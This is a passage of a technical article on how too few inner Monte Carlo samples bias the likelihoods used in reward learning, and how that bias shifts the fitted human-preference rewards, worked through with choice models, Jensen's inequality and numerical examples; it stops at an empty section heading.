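# How nested Monte Carlo bias distorts inferred human preferences in reward learning

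## Reward learning and where it places one estimate inside another

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. It produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every behaviour of a robot or every answer of a chatbot, with higher numbers for the ones people prefer. Engineers then train the robot or chatbot to earn high numbers. The approach is useful when nobody can write the rule by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to express success in terms of what the robot's sensors measure.

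Some reward-learning methods need a quantity that is too hard to compute exactly, such as a sum over trillions of possible behaviours. A program estimates it by random sampling, then uses that estimate inside a larger average over the human data. Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo. If the program takes too few samples for the inner estimate, the learned reward will be wrong, often in a predictable direction. This error is called nested bias, and collecting more human choices does not correct it.

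### From choices to scores

Comparisons are the simplest evidence about a reward. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one they preferred. They typically took three to five seconds to answer, and fifteen minutes to five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks.

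Turning such picks into numbers requires a choice model, meaning an assumed formula for the probability of each human choice under a candidate reward. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each option has a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

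Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so people should choose A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Economists have long used the same formula as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

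To fit the scores, a program looks for the ones that make the observed choices most probable. Say people compare A and B ten times and choose A seven times. For a candidate gap $s$ between the scores, the logarithm of the probability of those answers is

$$7 \log \sigma(s) + 3 \log \sigma(-s)$$

This is the log-likelihood. It equals −6.93 at a gap of 0 and −7.27 at a gap of 2, and it peaks at −6.11 when $s = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, the gap at which the model predicts that people choose A 70% of the time. A real reward model replaces the single number $s$ with the output of a neural network, but the principle is the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write the log-likelihood as a loss to minimize, to which each comparison adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer.

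A demonstration, in which a person performs the task, needs a formula for more than two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all the behaviours the person could have shown. They use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

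The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With three routes worth 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ still at 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum of 11.11 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

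The sum in the denominator is the normalizer, which makes the probabilities add to one. It is easy to compute for three routes. But a person who steers a robot through 20 steps, with four possible moves at each, could have produced $4^{20}$ different behaviours, about 1.1 trillion, and the normalizer has a term for each one.

### Monte Carlo averages, inner and outer samples

A Monte Carlo average approximates an average that is too hard to compute by averaging random draws instead. If half the people in a population favour A by 2 points and the other half favour B by 1 point, a person picked at random chooses A with probability $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27$, or about 0.57. When tastes vary continuously along many dimensions, this average usually has no formula, so a program draws some imaginary people at random and averages their probabilities. In the two-type example, if the program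 drew four people and three were of the first type, its estimate would be 0.73.

The four imaginary people are inner samples, and their number is $M$. The outer samples are the data points that the log-likelihood adds up, usually human choices or demonstrations, and their number is $N$. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, write the general form as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\!\left(y_n,\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(y_n, z_{n,m})\right)$$

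In this nested estimator, $y_n$ is a data point and the $z_{n,m}$ are the random draws made for it. The estimator averages the function $\phi$ over these draws (in the example, $\phi$ is one imaginary person's probability of choosing A), then applies $f$ to the average. In a log-likelihood, $f$ is the logarithm.

If $f$ is a straight line, estimates that are too high and too low cancel out over many data points, so even one inner sample per data point is enough. If $f$ curves, Jensen's inequality implies that these errors do not cancel. Rainforth and colleagues tested an example that used a logarithm and had a known exact answer. When they held $M$ fixed and increased $N$, the estimate converged to the wrong value.

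### Where the inner estimate enters

Reward learning produces this structure in at least five places.

| Source of the inner estimate | Outer samples | Inner samples | Curved function applied to the inner average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes that differ between people | People and their recorded choices | Randomly drawn tastes | Logarithm |
| A normalizer over too many behaviours to list | Demonstrations | Sampled behaviours | Logarithm |
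| The value a planning person expects | Observed actions | Simulated futures | Boltzmann formula, then logarithm |
| A response likelihood with no exact value | Pairs of responses | Random maskings of each response | Logarithm of the logistic function |
| The value of asking a question | Possible answers | Rewards drawn from the learner's current belief | Logarithm |

The oldest case is differing tastes, which economists handle with the mixed logit model. It averages the Boltzmann probability over a distribution of tastes. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that such models can approximate practically any pattern of choice by people who maximize some utility, and noted that computing the probabilities usually takes numerical integration or simulation. Zhao, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *Computational Strategies for Mixed Logit Estimation*, describe the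 current procedure. For each person, the program draws sets of tastes and, for each set, multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices that person made. It averages these products, takes the logarithm of the average, and adds the results across people. Mixed logit is common, and was used in 573 of the 1,279 health-related choice studies in a review that Zhao and colleagues cite.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It lets the strength of preference vary from comparison to comparison and averages 16 random draws inside the logarithm. The resulting gradients, which the paper describes as unbiased, are unbiased for the 16-draw objective but not for the exact objective it approximates, because the logarithm is taken after the averaging. A second version of the method assumes that preference strength follows a gamma distribution,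 which gives a formula for the average, so it needs no draws.

In learning from demonstrations, the normalizer is the main computational obstacle. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) notes that early methods computed it exactly, which is practical only when there are few states. Its method for real robots samples $M$ behaviours and takes the logarithm of a weighted average. It uses the same estimate of the normalizer for all $N$ demonstrations, so an error in that estimate does not average out across them.

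When a person plans ahead, the inner quantity is instead the utility they expect from each step, averaged over what might happen next and what they might do then. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this quantity to model the probability of each step someone takes through a small grid of streets to a restaurant. The grid was small enough to enumerate every case, so they needed no inner samples and had no nested bias. In a larger world, a program would have to simulate some futures and put their average utility into the Boltzmann formula, which would introduce nested bias because the formula is nonlinear. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a model of this kind to infer people's goals, with an estimated cost of the best plan inside the Boltzmann formula.

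Response likelihoods have to be estimated for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks. An ordinary language model writes one word fragment at a time, and multiplying the fragments' probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole response. Masked diffusion models have no such simple product, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, blank out random parts of a response, measure how well the model restores them, and average over eight such trials by default. They combine four of these averages into a score for each pair of responses, and show that the score is right on average but the loss computed from it is not. They add that the problem does not arise in the original version of their training method, direct preference optimization, which trains an ordinary language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

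Lastly, a learner that can choose its questions needs a way to measure how useful each one is. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a good question is both informative and easy enough for the person to answer with confidence. The usual measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Calculating it involves averaging an answer's probability over all the rewards that are still plausible, then taking the logarithm. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) approximates such averages with samples of the reward's parameters. A bad estimate of information gain changes which questions people are asked, and so which data the learner gets, but not the formula used to fit the reward.

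### Reward models with no inner samples

Most reward models for chatbots are not on this list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common design as a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with an extra output that produces a single number for each response. The same network always gives the same response the same score. Training subtracts one response's score from another's, applies the logistic function and takes the logarithm. No step estimates a score by random sampling, so an ordinary reward model of this type, trained on pairs, has no nested bias. Training on random batches of comparisons does not introduce this bias, because a batch is a sample of the outer data and the loss is a plain average over it.

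The ordinary model also has good statistical theory behind it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites several results showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when people differ in their preferences, the standard method generally fails to recover the population's average utility, however much data it has. Knox and colleagues object to the assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards collected during it. They compare a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a wall with one in which the car escapes with a scrape. Under the usual assumption, the first clip scores higher because the crash has not happened yet. Neither problem depends on inner samples, but one way to allow for differing preferences is a mixed logit model,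 which reintroduces the inner average.

### Ranking, reward scale and uncertainty

Calling a learner "confident" that A beats B can mean that it predicts people will choose A nearly every time, or that it has enough data to estimate the gap between A and B precisely. Nested bias can affect either kind of confidence, so it helps to distinguish them.

The first meaning concerns the reward scale, or how large the differences between scores are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 rank three options in the same order as scores of 4, 2 and 0, but the predicted share of people who choose the top option over the second rises from 73% to 88%. A system that picks the highest-scoring option will behave the same way under both. The scale does affect language-model training, which usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving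 the penalty.

Choices reveal the scale of rewards only relative to the noise in people's answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. Many methods therefore fix $\beta$ at 1 and let the size of the rewards account for the noise.

Uncertainty about the reward is the width of the confidence interval, or of the posterior distribution, around the fitted values. In the example of seven choices out of ten, the fitted gap was 0.85, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 2.20 by the standard large-sample formula. The interval includes zero, so the data don't settle even which option is preferred. With 700 choices out of 1,000, the fitted gap is still 0.85, so the reward scale is unchanged, but the interval is 0.71 to 0.98, about a tenth as wide. Such intervals are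 hard to compute for neural networks, so Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on resampled data and measured how much they disagreed. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks using it to choose questions made the results worse.

The two quantities are linked through $\beta$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that, given the same answers, a learner that assumes a higher $\beta$ concentrates its belief on fewer possible rewards. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether A is one point better or one point worse than B, then sees a person choose A once. Its belief that A is better rises to 73% if it assumes $\beta = 1$, and to 95% if it assumes $\beta = 3$. In the paper's simulations, assuming too high a $\beta$ damaged the learned reward more than assuming too low a $\beta$.

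## Why too few inner samples bias the result, and in which direction

A nested estimator applies a function $f$ to an average of $M$ inner draws for each data point, then averages the results over the $N$ data points. Write $\gamma$ for the exact inner average and $\hat\gamma_M$ for the estimate from $M$ draws. The estimate is right on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat\gamma_M] = \gamma$. The trouble starts when the program applies $f$, and the nested bias at a data point is

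$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat\gamma_M)] - f(\gamma)$$

### An example with the logarithm

Suppose half of a population would make the recorded choice with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. A randomly picked person makes it with probability 0.5, so the correct contribution to the log-likelihood is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.693$.

A program that draws one imaginary person gets 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The logarithms are −1.609 and −0.223, which average −0.916. If it draws two people, the inner average is 0.2 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0.8 a quarter of the time, so the expected logarithm is −0.805. With ten people it is −0.712. In each case the inner average has the correct expected value, 0.5, but its expected logarithm is lower than the correct value, log 0.5 = −0.693.

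The bias arises because the logarithm is steep at small values and flatter at larger ones. If the true value is 0.5, underestimating it by 0.3 lowers the logarithm by 0.92, while overestimating it by 0.3 raises the logarithm by only 0.47.

### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality is the general form of this observation. A function is concave if its graph bends downward, as the logarithm's does, and convex if it bends upward, as the square's does. For any random quantity $X$,

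$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \le f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \ \text{ if } f \text{ is concave}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \ \text{ if } f \text{ is convex}$$

The two sides differ whenever $f$ is strictly curved and $X$ varies. Huang and Courville (2019), in *Note on the bias and variance of variational inference*, give a picture of the logarithmic case. Each possible value of the inner average gives a point on the logarithm's curve, and the centre of mass of these points lies below the curve. With more draws, the points bunch together and their centre moves up towards the curve. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that an extra draw never lowers the expected logarithm.

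### The size of the bias

Jensen's inequality gives the direction. To get the size, write the inner estimate as $\hat\gamma_M = \gamma + e$, where $e$ is the sampling error, and expand $f$ to second order:

$$f(\gamma + e) \approx f(\gamma) + f'(\gamma)\,e + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\gamma)\,e^2$$

The error averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Its square averages to $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single inner draw. That leaves

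$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{f''(\gamma)\,\sigma^2}{2M}$$

The bias is therefore larger when $f$ curves more sharply or the draws vary more, and doubling the number of draws roughly halves it. For the logarithm, $f''(\gamma) = -1/\gamma^2$, and the formula becomes $-\sigma^2/(2M\gamma^2)$. For a given $M$, this bias depends on the relative variance $\sigma^2/\gamma^2$, which is the variance of a draw divided by the square of its mean.

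In the example, $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the formula gives $-0.18/M$. The last column of the table shows the expected logarithm converted back into a probability.

| Inner draws | Expected logarithm | Actual bias | Bias by the formula | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.916 | −0.223 | −0.180 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.805 | −0.112 | −0.090 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −0.712 | −0.019 | −0.018 | 0.49 |

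Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, proved that the formula becomes exact for the logarithm as $M$ grows, provided that the draws do not have extremely heavy tails and the average of $1/\hat\gamma_M$ stays finite. A mixed logit model with normally distributed tastes satisfies both conditions. Huang and Courville's bound does not require a large $M$, only that the standard deviation of the inner average be smaller than its mean, but it is loose. For two draws in the example, it allows a gap of up to 1.24, while the actual gap is 0.11.

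### Why more outer data cannot help

The formula contains $M$ but not $N$. Each data point has the same kind of error in the same direction, so averaging over more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With two inner draws, 100 data points like the one in the example have an average of −0.805 ± 0.05. With 10,000 data points, the average is still −0.805, but the margin of error shrinks to ±0.005, which leaves the correct value of −0.693 further outside it.

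A log-likelihood is a sum over $N$ data points. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) point out in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* that the bias of this sum grows in proportion to $N$, while its random error grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. In the example, 100 data points produce a bias of −11 and a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 data points, they are −1,116 and 50.

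Rainforth and colleagues state the general result in two theorems. In Theorem 6, they show that if the inner estimate has any chance of being wrong, the nested estimator is biased for some function $f$, however large $N$ becomes. The proof uses $f(y, w) = (\gamma(y) - w)^2$, the squared distance between an estimate $w$ and the exact value $\gamma(y)$. This function is always 0 when the inner value is exact, but with an imperfect estimate it is sometimes positive and never negative, so its average is above 0. The proof does not depend on how the program obtained the inner estimate, so it also covers approximations that use no random draws.

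By Theorem 7, if the inner estimate is right on average but varies for at least some data points, a strictly convex $f$ makes the expected result too high and a strictly concave $f$ makes it too low. The average of $N$ identically distributed terms has the same expectation as a single term, so the expected result does not depend on $N$, and the theorem follows from applying Jensen's inequality to one term.

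An earlier workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2016), reached a similar conclusion for any way of combining the inner estimates, not just a plain average. It showed that no pairing of an inner and an outer method is unbiased for every $f$, assuming that the inner method's errors push the result in the same direction for every $f$. This assumption excludes cases in which the inner and outer errors happen to cancel. The proof uses the squared distance above and its negative. An imperfect inner estimate pushes the first up and the second down, which contradicts the assumption. The 2018 theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only the plain average.

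The bias generally varies from candidate to candidate. If it lowered every candidate's log-likelihood equally, it would do little harm to the fitted reward. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) gives an example in which moving the logarithm inside the average, as a single-draw estimate does, leads to "a completely different maximiser".

### Working out the direction

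The direction of the bias depends on which quantity the program estimates without bias and what it then does with that estimate. For example, a minus sign in front of a logarithm turns a concave function into a convex one, which reverses the bias. The table applies this to the places where reward learning uses an inner estimate.

| Quantity estimated without bias | What the program computes from it | Expected error |
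|---|---|---|
| Choice probability averaged over tastes | Its logarithm, added to the log-likelihood | Log-likelihood too low |
| Normalizer over all behaviours | Its logarithm, subtracted from the log-likelihood | Log-likelihood too high |
| Probability of an answer, averaged over rewards drawn afresh for that answer | Its logarithm, subtracted in the information gain | Information gain too high |
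| Score difference between two responses | Logarithm of the logistic function | Log-likelihood too low |
| Score difference between two options | Logistic function | Probability too close to 0.5 |

In the last row, the direction of the bias depends on the sign of the score difference, because the logistic function is convex for negative scores and concave for positive ones. A true score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the estimated difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the computed probability is 0.50 or 0.98, which averages 0.74. A true difference of −2 gives a probability of 0.12, and the same noise raises the average to 0.26.

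Sampling too few behaviours makes the estimated logarithm of a normalizer too low on average, but noise in the scores can make it too high, because the logarithm of a normalizer is a convex function of the scores. Suppose two options both have a true score of 0, so the logarithm of the normalizer is $\log 2 = 0.693$. If the estimate of each score is off by 1, up or down at random, the expected result is 0.910. *Score-based Generative Modeling in Latent Space* (2021), a paper on image-generating models, describes this effect in a standard estimate of how well a model fits test data. That estimate is normally too low on average, but it can be too high when the logarithms of the quantities being averaged are noisy. In the paper's experiments, the noise was large enough to make the estimate unreliable.

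For some functions, the bias has no consistent direction. Rainforth and colleagues simulated a clinic that treats a patient only if the estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold, and the bias in the number of patients treated went up and down as $M$ changed. Suppose a patient's true chance is 30% and the threshold is 35%, so the clinic should not treat. With one simulated outcome, it treats by mistake 30% of the time. With two, a single success is enough to pass the threshold, and the error rate rises to 51%. With three, the patient needs two successes, and the error rate falls to 22%. The second-order formula does not apply to a jump like this, although *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives a result for threshold problems in which the leading part of the bias still shrinks in proportion to $1/M$.

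### Where the formula fails

The second-order formula assumes that the inner average is usually close to its true value, which is false when the relative variance is large. Suppose one person in a hundred is certain to make the recorded choice, and everyone else makes it with probability 0.001. The true average is about 0.011, and the relative variance is 82. For a single draw, the formula gives a bias of −40.9, but the actual bias is −2.3. For ten draws, the formula gives −4.1, and the actual bias is −1.95. The direction is still right, since Jensen's inequality involves no approximation, but the formula's estimate of the size is useless until $M$ is well above 82.

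A worse failure occurs when all the draws can be zero. Many models in cognitive science can simulate a person's response but have no formula for its probability. The obvious estimate is the share of simulated responses that match the real one. If the true probability is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of ten simulations will match. The logarithm of zero is undefined, or minus infinity by convention, so the expected estimate of the log probability is minus infinity too.

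Programs have to work around this, and the workaround can change the direction of the bias. Van Opheusden and colleagues study one that adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of simulations. In this example it gives an expected logarithm of −2.33, when the correct value is −4.61. That corresponds to a probability of almost 10% for an event whose true probability is 1%. The estimate is therefore too high, whereas the logarithm alone would make it too low.

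For rare responses, the bias depends mainly on the product $pM$, where $p$ is the probability of the response and $M$ is the number of simulations used to estimate it. The bias is small when $pM$ is well above 1 and grows without limit as $pM$ approaches 0. This is a problem for human data because people occasionally make mistakes that are very unlikely under the model. In an example experiment of about 500 trials, the participant answers at random 1% of the time. Correct answers have a probability of at least 0.5, so a few simulations are enough. A glaring mistake has a probability of 0.005, and estimating its logarithm properly takes well over 200 simulations. A single response with a probability below $1/(2M)$ can shift the log-likelihood by a point or more, and researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another.

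### Three cases that escape

Rainforth and colleagues identify three kinds of problem in which a program can avoid nested bias or make it disappear as the outer data grow.

If $f$ is linear, the average of $f(\hat\gamma_M)$ equals $f(\gamma)$, even with a single inner draw per data point. Predicting what share of a population will choose A is such a problem, because it averages probabilities without taking a logarithm.

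If the data points can take only a few distinct values, the program can make one inner estimate for each value and reuse it. For example, a survey with three questions and two possible answers to each has six outcomes, each a question paired with an answer. With 6,000 responses and ten draws per response, the program uses 60,000 draws, and each logarithm in the running example has a bias of about −0.018. If it divides the same 60,000 draws among the six outcomes, each gets 10,000 and the bias falls to about −0.00002. Some bias remains for any finite number of draws, but it shrinks as the data grow, because each outcome gets more draws. Reusing estimates doesn't work when nearly every data point is unique, as with comparisons of chatbot responses.

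**Polynomials.** Multiplying two independent draws gives an unbiased estimate of $\gamma^2$, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, here $\gamma \times \gamma$. In the running example, $\gamma^2$ is 0.25. The expected result is 0.295 if the program squares the average of two draws, and exactly 0.25 if it multiplies the same two draws together. Higher powers need one independent draw for each factor. Rainforth and colleagues built this method partly on *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016), which used it for squares.

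The same trick might avoid the logarithm. The likelihood of a whole dataset is a product of probabilities, so multiplying independent estimates of them gives an unbiased result. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that this fails in practice when each estimate is the share of simulations that match the response, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. With 100 responses, each with a probability of 0.5, and two simulations per response, the chance of avoiding a zero is about 3 in 10 trillion. The estimate is correct on average only because, very rarely, it is enormously too large.

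The logarithm is not a polynomial, and no clever use of a fixed number of match-or-miss draws can make up for that. Van Opheusden and colleagues cite a 1950 result by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: with $M$ such draws, the only functions of $p$ that have an unbiased estimator are polynomials of degree $M$ or less. The logarithm needs infinitely many terms:

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots$$

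*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this series to training language models on problems with checkable answers. The inner samples are the model's attempts at each problem, and training aims to raise the logarithm of its chance $p$ of solving that problem. The paper proves that averaging the training signal over the successful attempts, and skipping any problem with none, gives an unbiased gradient for the first $M$ terms of the series. Dropping the remaining terms multiplies each problem's gradient by $1-(1-p)^M$, the chance of at least one success in $M$ attempts. With ten attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time keeps 99.9% of its gradient, while one that it solves 1% of the time keeps less than 10%. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identify this shrinkage as a distortion of training, because the hardest problems lose the most influence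 when every problem gets the same number of attempts.

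## How a biased objective moves the fitted reward

Fitting selects the reward with the highest log-likelihood, so an error matters only if it affects some candidates more than others. Suppose a program compares two candidate rewards. Under the first, half the population would make each recorded choice with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example. Under the second, everyone would make it with probability 0.48. The exact log-likelihoods are −0.693 and −0.734 per choice, so the first reward fits better. With two inner draws per choice, the first reward's expected log-likelihood drops to −0.805. The second reward's stays at −0.734 because drawing people who are all alike produces no sampling error, so the program wrongly selects the second reward. With ten draws, the first reward's expected log-likelihood is −0.712, which is again higher than the second's.

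### The shift formula

Usually the candidates form a continuum, described by parameters $\theta$ such as the weights on different features of a behaviour. Let $L(\theta)$ be the exact expected log-likelihood per data point. The nested bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/M$, so write it as $B(\theta)/M$. On average, the program maximizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{B(\theta)}{M}$$

At the exact optimum, $\theta^*$, the slope of $L$ is zero. Close to $\theta^*$ the slope is about $-I\,(\theta - \theta^*)$, where $I$ is the information, a measure of how sharply $L$ curves downward at its peak. The new optimum $\theta_M$ is where this slope and the slope of the bias cancel out, which gives

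$$\theta_M - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{M}\, I^{-1}\, \nabla B(\theta^*)$$

With one parameter, the shift in its fitted value is the slope of the bias divided by the information $I$ and by $M$. With several parameters, $\nabla B$ is a list of slopes and $I$ is a matrix. A constant bias has no slope, so it causes no shift.

A bias with a given slope moves the optimum further when the objective's peak is flatter. In the Bradley-Terry model with a single score gap, each comparison contributes information of $p(1-p)$ to the curvature of the peak, where $p$ is the choice probability. This is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so the same slope moves the fit about 11 times as far at the larger gap.

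*SAUSS* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of the gradient. At the true parameters, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero if the probabilities are exact, but generally not if they are estimated with a fixed number of draws inside the logarithm, so the fit converges to different parameters. *Higher-order properties of approximate estimators* (Kristensen and Salanie, 2013) derives a more general expansion, which covers objectives approximated by simulation or on a grid and includes the effect on the variance of the estimate.

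The shift formula is a local approximation. It assumes a single best reward, a smooth bias and an $M$ large enough to keep the shift small. It cannot describe the example with two candidates, where the fit jumps from one to the other.

### Three patterns

The direction of the shift depends on how the bias varies with the reward. In the table, the relative variance is again for a single inner draw, and $v$ is the variance of the estimated score difference after averaging over all $M$ draws.

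| Inner estimate | Expected error in the log-likelihood per data point | Rewards that gain from the error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability inside the logarithm | Minus the relative variance, divided by $2M$ | Those with low relative variance |
| Normalizer | Plus the relative variance, divided by $2M$ | Those with high relative variance |
| Noisy score inside the logistic function | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,p(1-p)$ | Those with little score noise, or with $p$ far from 0.5 |

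An averaged probability has low relative variance when all the simulated people would choose alike, so mixed logit models with too few draws tend to underestimate how much tastes vary. The fit moves towards rewards for which the estimate is more accurate, which partly limits the error.

A normalizer behaves in the opposite way. Its relative variance is high when a few behaviours with very large rewards dominate the sum but the program rarely draws them. Most of the time the program misses these behaviours, so it underestimates the normalizer and gives the demonstrations too much probability. The fit therefore moves towards rewards that make the estimate worse and the shift formula less reliable.

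For a noisy score, the error is the same whichever option the person chose, because $\log\sigma(s)$ and $\log\sigma(-s)$ have the same curvature, $-p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, the log-likelihood is too low by at most $v/8$ per comparison, where $v$ is the variance of the score. For masked diffusion models, Zhu and colleagues proved a looser bound, the average standard deviation of the score.

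### A noisy score, worked in full

Suppose two routes for a delivery robot differ by one minute, and each minute saved is worth $\theta$ points. The true value of $\theta$ is 1, so people choose the faster route with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. For each comparison, the program estimates the time saved by averaging $M$ simulated trips. The estimate is right on average and has variance $v$.

The program multiplies this estimate by $\theta$ to get the score, so the variance of the score is $\theta^2 v$. By the formula in the table, the expected error in the log-likelihood is

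$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^2 v\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\theta)$$

Its slope at $\theta = 1$ has two parts. One comes from the factor $\theta^2$ and equals $-v\,p(1-p)$. The other comes from the change in $p(1-p)$ as $\theta$ grows, and equals $+v\,p(1-p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$. Dividing both by the information, $p(1-p)$, gives the shift:

$$-v + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)v = -1.00\,v + 0.23\,v = -0.77\,v$$

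Now suppose the program is given the exact time saved, but the score also includes a fuel cost at a known price. The two routes use the same amount of fuel on average, and the program estimates the difference by simulation. This adds noise of variance $v$ to the score whatever the value of $\theta$. The variance no longer has a $\theta^2$ factor, so the −1.00$v$ term disappears, and the fitted $\theta$ now rises by 0.23$v$.

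The direction of the shift in the fitted $\theta$ depends on whether the noise scales with $\theta$. If it does, a smaller $\theta$ makes the score less noisy, which raises the expected log-likelihood. If the noise is independent of $\theta$, a smaller $\theta$ doesn't reduce it. A larger $\theta$ slightly reduces how much the noise lowers the expected log-likelihood, because it moves the score to a straighter part of the curve.

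In the second case, the best-fitting $\theta$ makes the average predicted probability equal the share of people who chose the faster route, which is 0.731. Independent noise pulls this average towards 0.5, so $\theta$ has to rise to bring it back.

These are approximations for small $v$. If the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, $v$ is 0.25 and an exact calculation is easy.

| Type of noise | Fitted $\theta$ by the formula | Exact fitted $\theta$ | Predicted share choosing the faster route |
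|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies with $\theta$ | 0.81 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Independent of $\theta$ | 1.06 | 1.06 | 74% |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 0.23, so a shift of −0.18 would go unnoticed. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.02 and the shift is about eight times as large. To keep the shift small relative to the standard error, $M$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{N}$. The econometrician Lung-Fei Lee established this in 1995 for draws that are independent across observations, as *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) recounts. If $M$ grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to the standard error.

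In medical statistics, risk factors measured with error are a close counterpart to the noisy score. Stefanski and Carroll (1985) studied this problem in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression* because of the Framingham Heart Study, where about a quarter of the variation in one group's blood pressure readings came from fluctuations within each man. Averaging $m$ readings divides the error variance by $m$, just as averaging $M$ inner samples divides it by $M$. Their expansion multiplies the inverse information matrix by two bias terms. For a single predictor and a score difference of 1, these come to −1.00$v$ and +0.23$v$, as in the first version of the robot example.

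Stefanski and Carroll expected such errors to shrink the coefficients in most studies. They were surprised to find that the errors can also inflate the coefficients when most people have a very high or very low risk, which does not happen in linear regression. In the robot example, the effect changes from shrinking to inflating when the true score difference exceeds about 2.4, which corresponds to a choice probability of 92%.

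They also ran a small simulation with 100 repetitions per setting. The true coefficient was 1.4, and each person's risk factor was the average of two noisy readings. With 300 people, ordinary logistic regression underestimated the coefficient by 0.21 on average. With 600, it underestimated it by 0.22, although the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.52 to 0.33. When a tenth of the reading errors came from a distribution five times as wide, the average underestimate grew to about 0.5. Correcting for the bias made the estimates more variable. With normally distributed errors, the corrections increased the mean squared error at 300 people and reduced it slightly at 600.

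### When the ranking changes

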